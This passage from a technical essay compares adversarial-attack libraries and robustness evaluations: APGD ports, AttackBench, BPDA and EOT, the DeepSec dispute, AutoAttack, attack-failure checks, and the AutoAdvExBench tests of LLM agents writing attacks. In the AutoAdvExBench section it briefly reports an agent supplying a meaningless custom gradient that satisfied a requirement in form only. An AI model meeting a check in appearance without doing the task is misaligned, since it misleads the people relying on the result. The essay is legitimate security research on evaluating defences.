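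### An attack designed to need no tuning

The largest disagreement concerns APGD (Auto-PGD), an attack meant to spare users from choosing settings. Croce and Hein (2020) argued in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that ordinary PGD often makes models look too robust because its step size is fixed and may be wrong for the model.

APGD uses momentum and starts with a step size of 2ε, which is large enough to cross the whole allowed region. It can halve the step size at checkpoints, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and then at shorter intervals. It does so if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at that checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far.

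Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the models. Croce and Hein described the number of steps as APGD's only free setting.

A library has to choose the number of steps, the loss and how often to restart from a random point. Croce and Hein ran the cross-entropy version for 100 steps without random restarts. Torchattacks defaults to ten steps, one start and cross-entropy. Under the published rule, a ten-step run has its first checkpoint after step 3 and checkpoints after nearly every step from step 5 on, which leaves much less time to explore. ART uses five random starts, and AdvLib uses one start and a different loss.

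### Five restarts under a limit

On CIFAR-10 under L1, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, and ART's version scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues inspected the code and attributed the lower score to the restarts. Running five starts at one budget uses up passes that the search needs to try smaller budgets.

This can happen with the two-feature model from the first section, whose smallest successful change under L∞ is just over 0.2. Suppose the search begins at 0.05 and each run takes 100 steps, or 200 passes. With one start per budget, the search fails at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, succeeds at 0.4, and uses its six remaining runs to lower the budget to about 0.203. With five starts, each failed budget uses 1,000 passes, so the search spends all 2,000 passes failing at 0.05 and 0.1 and never tries a budget large enough for the attack to work.

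Nothing is wrong with the attack in this example. Restarting only adds time for someone who tests a model at one budget with no limit on passes, and each new start can find errors that earlier ones missed. ART's choice may come from the original paper, whose introduction mentions five restarts for each white-box attack in Croce and Hein's test suite. However, *Less is more*, a study of that suite, found that the benefit of random starts may depend on the model's architecture.

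ART's L∞ results fit this explanation. On the undefended model, where small budgets often succeed, ART's APGD scored 93.2%, compared with 99% for the original. On a model with strong adversarial training, where more of the search's attempts fail, it scored 63.5%, compared with 98.4%. It also found no error for 11% of the images, while the original found one for every image.

Restarts explain the L1 result less well, because the same default of five restarts should apply under all three norms. On the undefended model, ART's APGD is within six points of the original under L∞ and within about two under L2, but under L1 it scores 12% against the original's 96%.

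Part of the L1 gap may come from comparing two different algorithms. AttackBench lists the version that scored 90.9% as APGD-ℓ1, a variant that Croce and Hein published in 2021 for the L1 distance. It lists the ART version as plain APGD, which the 2020 paper presents for L2 and L∞. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a short summary of the benchmark, attributes the 90.9% to AdvLib instead, but in the detailed results AdvLib's version averages about 81% on these five models.

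ART's version also uses a different mix of forward and backward passes. On the undefended model under L∞, the original used 958 forward and 938 backward passes per image, about one of each per step. ART's used 1,274 forward and 623 backward passes, so it took fewer gradient steps within the same limit.

ART's interface is a likely reason. APGD needs both the loss and its gradient at every step, but ART's `loss_gradient` returns only the gradient, so the attack has to run the model forward again to get the loss. Ordinary PGD doesn't need the loss value, and ART's PGD used almost equal numbers of forward and backward passes (1,010 and 980). If this explanation is right, the common wrapper puts ART's APGD at a disadvantage in any test that limits passes.

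### When the port beats the original

On ImageNet, AdvLib's port of APGD did better than the original code, scoring 95.9% against 36.2% under L2 and 97% against 39.1% under L∞. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein had proposed in the same paper as APGD.

Cross-entropy can fail when a model is very confident. Its gradient with respect to the input is:

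∇CE = (p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ pᵢ·∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

The z values are the raw scores, the p values are the probabilities, and y is the correct class. If p_y is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, every term becomes zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which never changes the predicted label, made PGD work much better.

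The DLR loss avoids the problem by dividing one difference between scores by another:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If a model gives scores of 6, 4 and 2 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the DLR loss unchanged but shrinks cross-entropy from 0.14 to a number so small that ordinary arithmetic rounds it to zero. DLR needs at least three classes, so it can't replace cross-entropy for a detector that chooses between "malicious" and "harmless".

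The loss may not explain the whole gap. The original authors' code for L1 scored 98% on the same ImageNet models, so if it also used cross-entropy there, that loss can work on these models. The benchmark alone can't show whether the loss explains the whole gap, because it never ran the two versions with the same loss.

On CIFAR-10, the two versions were almost equal under L∞, averaging 97.5% for the original and 96.2% for AdvLib. A developer who validated the port on that dataset would have concluded that changing the loss made no difference.

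The example also shows that two aims of an attack library can conflict. CleverHans's developers wanted reference implementations, and a faithful copy of APGD would have kept the cross-entropy loss. But that copy would have been worse at finding a model's errors on ImageNet.

### Carlini–Wagner in ART

Some differences are deliberate. ART's developers, Nicolae and colleagues, documented their changes to the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack in ART 1.0.0. They replaced the original's Adam optimizer with gradient descent and a line search that doubles or halves the step length as it looks for an improvement. They also simplified the rule for adjusting the constant c, which sets how much weight the attack gives the model's scores.

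ART's L∞ version differs more from the original, which takes more computation and doesn't guarantee that the change stays within a chosen ε. ART's version takes ε as a setting and replaces each pixel with a variable that can have any value. A smooth function then converts the variable back into a pixel value within the range ε allows. Two papers could therefore both report "Carlini–Wagner, L∞" but have run attacks that solve different problems.

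On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, ART's L2 version scored 84.8%, about 11 points below the versions in AdvLib, Foolbox and CleverHans. Its optimizer may be one cause, if the benchmarked release still had the line search, and the way it computes gradients may be another. ART's version used 475 forward and 1,524 backward passes, compared with 1,000 of each for CleverHans.

Cinà and colleagues found that some implementations differentiate two class scores separately and then subtract one gradient from the other. Subtracting the scores first and differentiating once gives the same answer with half the backward passes. ART's `class_gradient` method returns gradients class by class, which may encourage developers to differentiate the scores separately. The problem also occurs without a wrapper, as the original code of another attack, FAB, made about five times as many backward passes as forward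 ones.

### Crashes and silent failures

Several implementations stopped with errors. The original code of the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from an input the model already gets wrong, crashes unless it finds one for every image in the batch. Torchattacks' DeepFool fails on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes, because it reads past the end of a list. Foolbox's FMN has a similar bug in its L0 projection.

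Torchattacks' APGD failed without raising an error. It made one forward pass, no backward passes and no progress, so its 5.2% success rate on the undefended model was just the share of images that the model already got wrong. When Cinà and colleagues ran attacks on one image at a time instead of in batches of 128, the same implementation succeeded about 98.5% of the time, about the same as the original implementation and AdvLib's. Without a crash to warn them, a tester who saw only the 5.2% might have mistaken an ordinary network for an extremely robust one.

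This case also exposes a problem in AttackBench. Its formula gives a score of zero to an attack that causes no new errors, but the published score for Torchattacks' APGD in batches is 66%. AttackBench's scores for attacks with low success rates may therefore be unreliable. Critics had found implementation errors in an earlier comparison, DeepSec, so this is a known risk for benchmarks that run a lot of other people's code.

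### Why one library seemed twice as fast

Runtimes differed even between attacks that made nearly the same number of passes. In the main L∞ results for CIFAR-10, Foolbox's basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without a random start, took 692 seconds, while AdvLib's PGD took 282 seconds. Both used about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes. Foolbox uses a translation layer and AdvLib calls PyTorch directly, but these runtimes alone don't show that the layer caused the difference.

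However, the two times come from different models. The times are 692 and 261 seconds on the undefended model, and 451 and 282 seconds on the strongly trained one. The tests also ran on a shared cluster, where other people's work can affect the timing.

Other results point away from the translation layer. These are the times for the undefended model under L∞:

| Implementation | Seconds |
|---|---|
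| AdvLib, PGD | 261 |
| Foolbox, basic iterative method | 692 |
| Torchattacks, PGD | 696 |
| DeepRobust, PGD | 707 |
| Foolbox, FMN | 263 |
| AdvLib, FMN | 271 |

Torchattacks and DeepRobust also have no translation layer, but they took as long as Foolbox. Foolbox's FMN attack, which uses the layer, was as fast as AdvLib's.

A better explanation for the pattern is that AdvLib is the only one of the six libraries whose fixed-budget attacks accept a separate ε for each image in a batch. The search for the smallest budget soon needs this, because one image may be at 1/255 while another is at 8/255. With the other libraries, the tester has to group the images by ε and attack each group separately, which leaves much of the GPU idle. FMN needs no such search because it finds its own distance for each image. When Cinà and colleagues processed one image at a time, the difference almost disappeared,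 with Foolbox's basic iterative method taking 10.2 seconds and AdvLib's PGD taking 10.0.

### Version numbers and reporting rules

Library developers knew that implementations could differ and responded mainly with rules for reporting results. Foolbox gives a new minor version number to any release that could affect benchmark results.

ART and advertorch adopted a weaker form of the rule. Nicolae and colleagues told users that ART's results are consistent as long as the major and minor versions stay the same. But ART's last version digit covers all compatible bug fixes, including those that affect results. If a developer repairs a faulty step-size rule in PGD, the attack may become stronger while the major and minor versions stay the same. advertorch has the same problem, because Ding and colleagues ask users to report only the major and minor version.

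They also ask for detailed settings, which Foolbox's rule doesn't require. For PGD, a report should give the loss, the perturbation budget, the number of steps, the step size and whether the attack began at a random point. Reporting these settings for APGD would have revealed that AdvLib and the original code use different losses. The list omits the number of restarts, so following it might not have revealed the difference in ART.

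Rauber and colleagues ask researchers to report only the settings that differ from the defaults. A reader who knows the exact Foolbox version can look up the rest. Version numbers let readers compare results from one library over time, but two papers that use different libraries can both truthfully report "APGD, default settings" even though they used different losses, numbers of steps and numbers of restarts.

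The 2025 summary recommends that testers audit an implementation before relying on it. *AttackBenchLib*, the benchmark's newer package by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, makes this easier by giving attacks from different libraries a common format. A user can select ART's or Foolbox's PGD by name and run both on the same PyTorch model. The package lists four sources for APGD: the original code, AdvLib, ART and Torchattacks. It marks DeepRobust's DeepFool as not yet functional. DeepRobust also needs an old version of SciPy and works only on Python 3.9, and users have to install AdvLib separately.

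Cinà and colleagues promised a continuously updated ranking in the conference version of the AttackBench paper, published in April 2025. The leaderboard's front page still gives the paper's totals of 102 implementations and 815 comparisons. The libraries have changed since the paper's first version. ART, for example, released a fix to its PyTorch version of PGD in early 2025. The scores are for particular releases with particular defaults, so a current release may do better or worse.

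### Separating defaults from the interface

AttackBench ran the libraries unmodified, with their default settings, so each score reflects the combined effect of those settings, the attack's code and the interface to the model. To separate these effects, a tester would have to change one of the three at a time. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, by Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, suggests a way to organize such a test. It breaks attacks down into components, which a tester could vary separately.

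For APGD, a tester could first compare the original code, ART and AdvLib under matched settings, running each with one start and with five, and with cross-entropy and with DLR. That makes 12 combinations for each model and distance, all with the same number of steps and the same starting points. If ART's L∞ average rose from 77.5% to nearly 97.5% with one start, its default number of starts would explain the gap. The original code's average should then fall by a similar amount when it has to make five starts within the same limit.

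Any remaining difference would come from the search code or the interface. To test the interface alone, the tester could keep the original search code but get its gradients through ART's wrapper. The attack should then visit the same points as before, apart from small rounding differences. If it does, the wrapper is correct and its only disadvantage is the extra passes. Limiting gradient steps instead of passes should remove most of that disadvantage. If the points differ, the first step where they do shows where to look for the mistake.

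SecML-Torch already offers part of this set-up for PGD, since it can run its own version and Foolbox's through one interface. Its *Restarts and Ensembles* tutorial repeats PGD from several random points and keeps the strongest result for each image. Running both versions this way would hold the number of restarts fixed.

ART's L1 attack still needs to be tested against both the 2020 algorithm adapted to L1 and the 2021 variant. If ART never implemented the attack that scored 90.9%, its score of 26% would not show that two versions of the same attack disagree.

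## Can a ready-made attack test a new defence?

Even a faultless copy of a published attack may be the wrong test for a new defence. This leads to an objection to shared attack libraries:

1. A uniform interface makes it easy to run many standard attacks.
2. A new defence can stop standard attacks without making the model robust.
3. Easy testing can therefore give people confidence in defences that don't work.

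The interface makes testing easy, since a Torchattacks user needs only two lines of code. There are many documented cases of defences that beat standard attacks without being robust. Whether libraries cause the resulting false confidence depends on what testers would do without them. If testers would write their own attacks and those would be just as weak, the library isn't the cause.

### How rounding stops an attack

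The two-feature model shows how a defence can stop an attack without making the model much harder to fool. Suppose a defender tries to remove small malicious changes by rounding each feature to one decimal place before passing it to the model, as in the earlier `CompositeModel` example.

The rounding function's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so FGSM returns the input (0.5, 0.4) unchanged, and each of PGD's 100 steps also leaves it unchanged. PyTorch returns the zero gradient without raising an error, so the tester sees a normal run with an attack success rate of 0%.

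Estimating the gradient from tiny changes doesn't help either, because raising a from 0.50 to 0.51 leaves the rounded value at 0.5. But a black-box attack that tries larger changes immediately finds that lowering a by 0.1 cuts the score by 0.2.

In that case the black-box attack does better than the white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list this among the signs that a defence is hiding its gradient. They give four others:

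- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some inputs.

Rounding makes this input slightly more robust. The smallest L∞ change that causes an error rises from just over 0.2 to just over 0.25. But rounding makes some other inputs less robust. For example, the input (0.351, 0.649) is next to two rounding thresholds, so a change of just over 0.001 now causes an error, compared with 0.018 before. With plain PGD, both inputs would appear perfectly robust.

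### BPDA: a substitute for the missing gradient

Athalye and colleagues' remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence exactly as it is on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces its derivative with that of a smoother function that behaves similarly. Rounding changes its input very little, so the identity function, which changes nothing, is a good substitute. For a model f behind a defence d, this gives:

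∇ₓ f(d(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point d(x)

On the two-feature model, BPDA passes the loss gradient (−2, 1) back through the rounding step unchanged, so FGSM with ε = 0.3 again reaches (0.2, 0.7) and succeeds.

Smaller steps also work, but the loss rises unevenly. With steps of 0.04, the input needs seven steps to cause an error, and the loss rises only on the second, fourth and seventh. BPDA keeps moving the input in the same direction while the loss is flat. APGD, however, would halve its step in response to those flat stretches, so adding BPDA to an attack that tunes itself may mean revisiting the tuning. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step is only approximately right.

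They also found that the real defence has to stay in the forward pass. When they used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. Foolbox's original `CompositeModel` can have the same problem. If its second model omits the rounding, it computes the gradient at the unrounded input. This makes no difference for a linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere, but it can for a neural network.

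### Who chooses the substitute

advertorch leaves the choice to the user. Ding and colleagues provide a wrapper that takes the defence and either a substitute function or the replacement backward pass itself. For the rounding defence:

```python
def rounding(x):
    return torch.round(x * 10) / 10

defence = BPDAWrapper(rounding, forwardsub=lambda x: x)
defended = torch.nn.Sequential(defence, model)
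```

The user can now pass `defended` to any of the library's gradient attacks.

The identity isn't always the right substitute, though. Suppose the defence also inverts each feature, computing 1 − x before rounding, and the defender has adjusted the model to give the same scores as before. With the identity as its substitute, the attack gets a gradient of (2, −1) and moves the input to (0.8, 0.1), where the score is 1.5 and the model is more certain of the correct answer. With `forwardsub=lambda x: 1 - x`, the gradient changes sign, and the attack reaches (0.2, 0.7) as before. The attacker therefore needs to know what the defence does in order to choose a substitute.

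ART stores the substitute with the defence. Its defences that prepare the input have a method called `estimate_gradient`, which by default returns the gradient it receives. In outline, the rounding defence would be:

```python
class Rounding(Preprocessor):
    def __call__(self, x, y=None):
        return np.round(x, 1), y

    def estimate_gradient(self, x, grad):
        return grad
```

When an attack needs a gradient, ART's model wrapper gets one from the model and passes it back through this method, so every gradient attack in the library applies BPDA to the defence automatically. This is convenient for rounding but wrong for the inverting defence, unless its developer overrides the default. Automatic BPDA also works only if the user declares the defence to ART. If the rounding is inside the PyTorch model, ART has no separate defence whose gradient it can estimate, and the attack gets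 gradients of zero from PyTorch.

### Random defences and defences that loop

Some defences change the input at random each time the model runs. A gradient from one run then describes only that run. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many runs:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Here t₁, …, tₙ are random draws of the transformation. Suppose a defence hides one of the two features, chosen at random, by replacing it with 0.5, and judges an input by its average score over many runs. The loss gradient is (0, 1) in a run that hides a and (−2, 0) in a run that hides b. With ε = 0.4, a sign step based on one run moves only one feature, and the average score stays positive, at 0.35 or 0.15. The averaged gradient is (−1, 0.5), so a step based on it moves both features, to (0.1, 0.8), where the average score is −0.05.

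PGD already averages a little over random transformations, because each step draws a new one. Noisier defences need many draws per step, which takes a lot of compute. One repaired attack described below averages over 2,000 random points. At one forward and one backward pass per point, a single step would exceed AttackBench's entire limit of 2,000 passes per image. ART's wrapper, described earlier, averages over random transformations and so offers EOT without any change to the attack.

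Other defences run a long clean-up loop that moves the input toward normal data. Differentiating through hundreds of repetitions can produce a gradient that is close to zero or enormous. Athalye and colleagues avoid differentiating the loop by searching only among inputs that it would leave unchanged. Suppose normal inputs to the two-feature model satisfy a + b = 0.9 and the loop enforces this. The attacker writes every candidate as (z, 0.9 − z), so the score becomes 3z − 0.9. Lowering z from 0.5 to 0.2 then lowers the score from 0.6 to −0.3.

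### How often published defences failed

Athalye and colleagues tested these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Four fell to 0% accuracy under attack, and two more fell below 10%, so a defence can beat standard attacks without being robust. One of the two defences without hidden gradients was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

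Those results also made researchers test their own defences more carefully. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 recent defences they examined, even though almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks.

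This weakens the objection to libraries, because attacks that people wrote themselves also gave false confidence. A common mistake was to take an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence and run it unchanged on a new one. Many of the original attacks were also too complicated. Tramèr and colleagues always used simpler ones, built entirely from known techniques and as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. The original testers didn't understand well enough which technique suited which defence, and a library can't provide that understanding.

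Defences that detect attacks show why the attack's loss function matters so much. Suppose a classifier can output "cat", "dog" or "reject", and the attacker wants it to classify a cat as a dog. Ordinary cross-entropy rises whenever the score for "cat" falls relative to the others, so the attack may push the image into "reject", which is a success for the defence. A better search would reach "reject" even faster. The attacker needs a loss that rises only when the score for "dog" rises relative to both "cat" and "reject".

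An attack can also evade a detector by imitating the internal features of a real dog picture, which leaves a detector that relies on those features with little to distinguish the two. Tramèr and colleagues found this effective against many detectors. advertorch includes such an attack, `FastFeatureAttack`, but the tester has to realize that it applies and choose the layer and the picture to imitate.

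### The DeepSec dispute

DeepSec is the clearest case of a uniform platform producing misleading results. It implemented 16 attacks and 13 defences in PyTorch. *DEEPSEC: A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the first uniform system for evaluating and securing deep-learning models, and says users could determine whether a defended model they planned to deploy would resist current attacks.

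DEEPSEC generated attacks on undefended models and saved the altered images. It then trained the defended models and tested them on those images. Carlini (2019) objected in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* that this doesn't measure how well a defence resists attack, because no attack was designed against the defended model itself.

Suppose a "defence" retrains the two-feature model so that its score is 2b − a instead of 2a − b. The input (0.5, 0.4) scores 0.3 and is still classified correctly. The saved attack on the old model, (0.2, 0.7), scores 1.2 on the new one, so the defence looks effective. But a direct attack with the same budget moves the input to (0.8, 0.1), which scores −0.6 and is misclassified. Replaying saved attacks can also make a defence look weaker than a direct attack would. The saved input (0.2, 0.7) fools the rounding defence, while plain FGSM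 fails against it. Replaying attacks measures how well they transfer between models, which is useful to know but isn't what DeepSec's users were trying to find out.

Several of DeepSec's attacks were also too weak. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, DeepSec reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. DeepSec's Jacobian Saliency Map Attack succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for CleverHans's version. Carlini checked four attacks and one defence and found a significant flaw in each.

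Carlini also objected to how the paper reported its results. The paper judged defences by their average accuracy over all attacks. Suppose one defence keeps 90%, 90% and 0% accuracy under three attacks, and another keeps 50% under each. The first has the higher average, 60% against 50%, but an attacker would use the third attack and defeat it every time.

The paper also did not report how much results varied between runs. Carlini ran DeepSec's FGSM 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much variation, two single runs could differ by even 19 points by chance.

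Another DeepSec comparison used different sets of images for two versions of an attack. The one-step version had a reported success rate of 39%, measured only on the 134 images that had fooled the undefended model. The iterative version, which earlier work had found much stronger, had a reported rate of 16.3%, measured on all 1,000 images. The one-step attack therefore fooled the defended model on about 52 images and the iterative one on 163. In another test, attacks did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, one of the signs of a failing attack that Athalye and colleagues had listed the year before.

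### What the DeepSec authors replied

DeepSec's developers replied on GitHub, in the discussion that Carlini (2019) opened as *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*. They pointed out that their paper considered only attackers who know the model but not the defence. They argued that an adaptive attack depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. They added that users could run attacks on most defended models by replacing the file for the undefended model.

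They were right about skill, as Tramèr and colleagues' results later confirmed. But running an unmodified attack directly on each defended model takes no special skill, and they said their code could do this for most defences. Carlini replied that the paper should also state the limitation in its abstract and conclusions. A speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

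The argument about adversarial training was partly about how to compare defences fairly. Mądry and colleagues had trained large networks for 83 epochs, or passes through the data, using only attacked images. DeepSec trained a smaller network for 20 epochs and mixed in unaltered images. In the discussion *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (Carlini, 2019), DeepSec's developers admitted that the mixing was a mistake and promised to fix it, though they thought it did no harm. Mądry replied that it does make models less robust overall. The developers defended the smaller network and shorter training because they wanted to test every defence under the same conditions. Mądry accepted that as a possible way to compare defences, provided that each defence's other settings are tuned to those conditions.

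According to the *DEEPSEC* page on Ecosyste.ms, the code was last changed in May 2019 and has 15 open issues. The page doesn't show whether the changes included the promised fix.

Most of these faults don't come from having a uniform interface. ART, Foolbox and advertorch all let a user attack the defended model directly. Comparing the attacks with those in CleverHans would have exposed the weak ones. Averages and missing error bars can undermine any experiment. The demand for identical conditions, however, does come from the wish for uniformity. It can severely weaken a defence that needs a large network, just as a fixed set of attacks can make a defence that hides its gradient look stronger than it is.

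### AutoAttack as a minimum

Croce and Hein accept that no fixed set of attacks is enough but argue that every new defence should at least have to pass one. Their set, AutoAttack, requires no tuning and combines four attacks:

| Attack | What it uses | Length |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Gradients | 100 steps |
| APGD aimed at particular wrong classes | Gradients | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
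| FAB, a minimum-norm attack, aimed the same way | Gradients | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | Class scores only | 5,000 queries |

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, which avoids DeepSec's problem with averages.

The targeted version of APGD needs a modified loss. The DLR loss from the previous section divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the third-highest class is the target, a loss that compared the correct class with the target and kept that divisor would always be −1, so the attack would have no direction to follow. Croce and Hein therefore bring in the fourth-highest score:

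targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

Here z_y is the correct class's score, z_t is the target's, and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. With scores of 6, 4, 2 and 1 and the third class as the target, the loss is −4/4.5, or −0.89. The loss rises as the target's score rises.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. A ready-made attack can thus show that many defences are weaker than reported. Many of those papers had presumably used weaker ready-made attacks, or the same ones with poor settings.

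RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to test more than 120 defended models. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest known accuracy under any attack. The second figure can come from an adaptive attack, and any gap between the two shows how much AutoAttack overestimated the model's robustness.

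It is still easy to design a defence that passes AutoAttack without being robust. Rounding alone disables the three gradient attacks, and adding enough randomness to the scores can make the fourth, Square Attack, fail too. RobustBench flags a model if Square Attack lowers its accuracy more than the gradient attacks do, which catches some of these defences but misses those that make all four attacks fail.

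### Noticing that an attack has failed

A library can also help by telling the tester that an attack went wrong. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six automatic checks, each with a suggested remedy:

| Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it raises an error | BPDA |
| The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the input | Averaging over random changes |
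| The attack found an error on the way but returned a point that isn't one | Return the best point |
| The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
| The attack fools a surrogate but not the defended model | Attack the whole defence |
| The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | A different loss |

For the fourth check, "noticeably" means at least 1% of the total improvement. If the best loss fell from 2.0 to 0.5 over a whole run and the last ten steps brought it down from 0.53, those steps account for 2%, and the check gives a warning. (Pintor and colleagues write attacks as lowering a loss.)

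The third check exposed a fault in the libraries. In 2021, the PGD implementations in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks all returned the point from the last step, even when an earlier point had fooled the model and the last one had not. In tests of one defence that randomly transforms images, this hid errors for 33% of the images. A fault in a widely used library can affect far more papers than one in a researcher's private script, but fixing it also helps more people.

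Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven published defences, most of which were known to have had faulty evaluations, and repaired the attacks accordingly. They also ran both untargeted versions of APGD. The table shows accuracy under attack, as a percentage of 100 test images, with the lower of the two APGD results:

| Defence | Original attack | APGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
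| Defensive distillation | 95 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 28 | 9 |
| Random image transformations | 32 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 3 |

APGD did about as well as the repaired attack on four of the seven defences. The original evaluations of those four had used too few steps, or a loss or step rule that left the attack stuck, and APGD avoids such problems. It did worse on the three defences that disrupt the gradient. JPEG compression has no useful gradient, so Pintor and colleagues had to run APGD on the undefended network and test the resulting inputs on the defended one. The random transformations change the loss at each prediction. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, and a tiny change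 to the input can alter which outputs it keeps. To beat these defences, the researchers had to add BPDA or averaging. AutoAttack's other two attacks might have narrowed the gaps, but this experiment didn't include them.

The checks are easier to automate than the remedies. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that changing the loss or covering the whole defence takes human judgement. They also warn that a test with no warnings doesn't prove a model robust. Nor is a warning proof that a model is weak. On six defended models, including several from RobustBench, APGD failed for some inputs even with an unlimited budget. This proves that the search got stuck, since an attacker with no limit can always replace the image with one from another class, but it doesn't prove that the models make more errors within the normal budget of 8/255.

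Most of the checks need the loss, gradient or position at each step, so a library that returns only the final image doesn't provide enough information. Pintor and colleagues built their tool on SecML, which records these values. An attack written directly in PyTorch can record them too, if its developer adds the code.

### Can AI agents write the missing part?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but they had fixed procedures such as AutoAttack in mind. An AI agent that reads a defence's code, then writes, runs and revises an attack, is a different kind of automation.

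*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness. The agent had to produce altered versions of 1,000 images within a fixed budget, and it succeeded if the model's accuracy on them fell below half its accuracy on unaltered images. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers built an agent that had to complete four tasks in order: run the defence on tensors, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend that to a multi-step attack.

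Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only six of the 51 real implementations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 exercises and 11 real implementations. The tests cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Several generations of stronger models have followed since these tests in March 2025, so the results probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026. A full score may also be impossible, because a defence that works would keep its accuracy above the threshold.

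Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in the required form, made 22 of those differentiable, and attacked 13 successfully with FGSM and 11 with the longer attack. Half of its 40 failures therefore came before it had computed any gradients. Many defences altered images in ordinary Python code that was hard to turn into tensor operations. For some defences that used randomness, the agent had a correct version but didn't recognize it because its outputs never exactly matched the original's. Publishing defences with a standard model wrapper would spare both agents and human testers much of this work.

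Another nine failures came at the step of making the defence differentiable, where BPDA helps. Some defences had parts with no obvious differentiable version. In one case that got past this step, the agent gave the difficult part a custom gradient that just returned the sum of the input pixels. This met the requirement for a gradient but gave the attack no useful direction. The agent might have discovered the problem with a check like those Pintor and colleagues propose.

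Old code also hindered the agents. None of them broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Giving an agent the paper that described the defence, or a published attack on the same defence, didn't help. Carlini and colleagues think the agents usually got stuck before such information became useful. They suggest building a similar benchmark for defences of language models, a younger field with far fewer published defences.

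## What independence costs in speed and upkeep

Supporting several learning libraries can slow an attack down, and it gives developers more to repair whenever one of those libraries changes. Most of the argument has been about speed. Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Foolbox Native* that the original Foolbox gave up performance to work with several learning libraries, that the same was true of ART, and that advertorch regained the speed by supporting only PyTorch. They presented their rewrite, which runs on EagerPy, as the first attack library that was both fast and independent of any one learning library. Rauber and colleagues wrote that EagerPy's translation adds "virtually no computational overhead". Ding and colleagues gave speed inside a training loop as a reason to write for PyTorch alone. None of these three papers reports timings.

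Rauber and colleagues describe version 3 of Foolbox as much faster than versions 1 and 2, and release 3.2.0 added a comparison of the three, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*. But the versions differ in more than one way. Version 2 introduced attacks on whole batches of images but still used NumPy for the arithmetic, which version 3 moved to the model's own machine-learning library. *foolbox-native*, a prototype of version 3, let users keep the old wrappers. Its developers warned that this was slower but said users would still benefit from the batched attacks.

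The old design was therefore slow for three reasons: it copied data between the CPU and the GPU, did the attack's arithmetic on the CPU, and processed images one at a time.

### What a trip through NumPy costs

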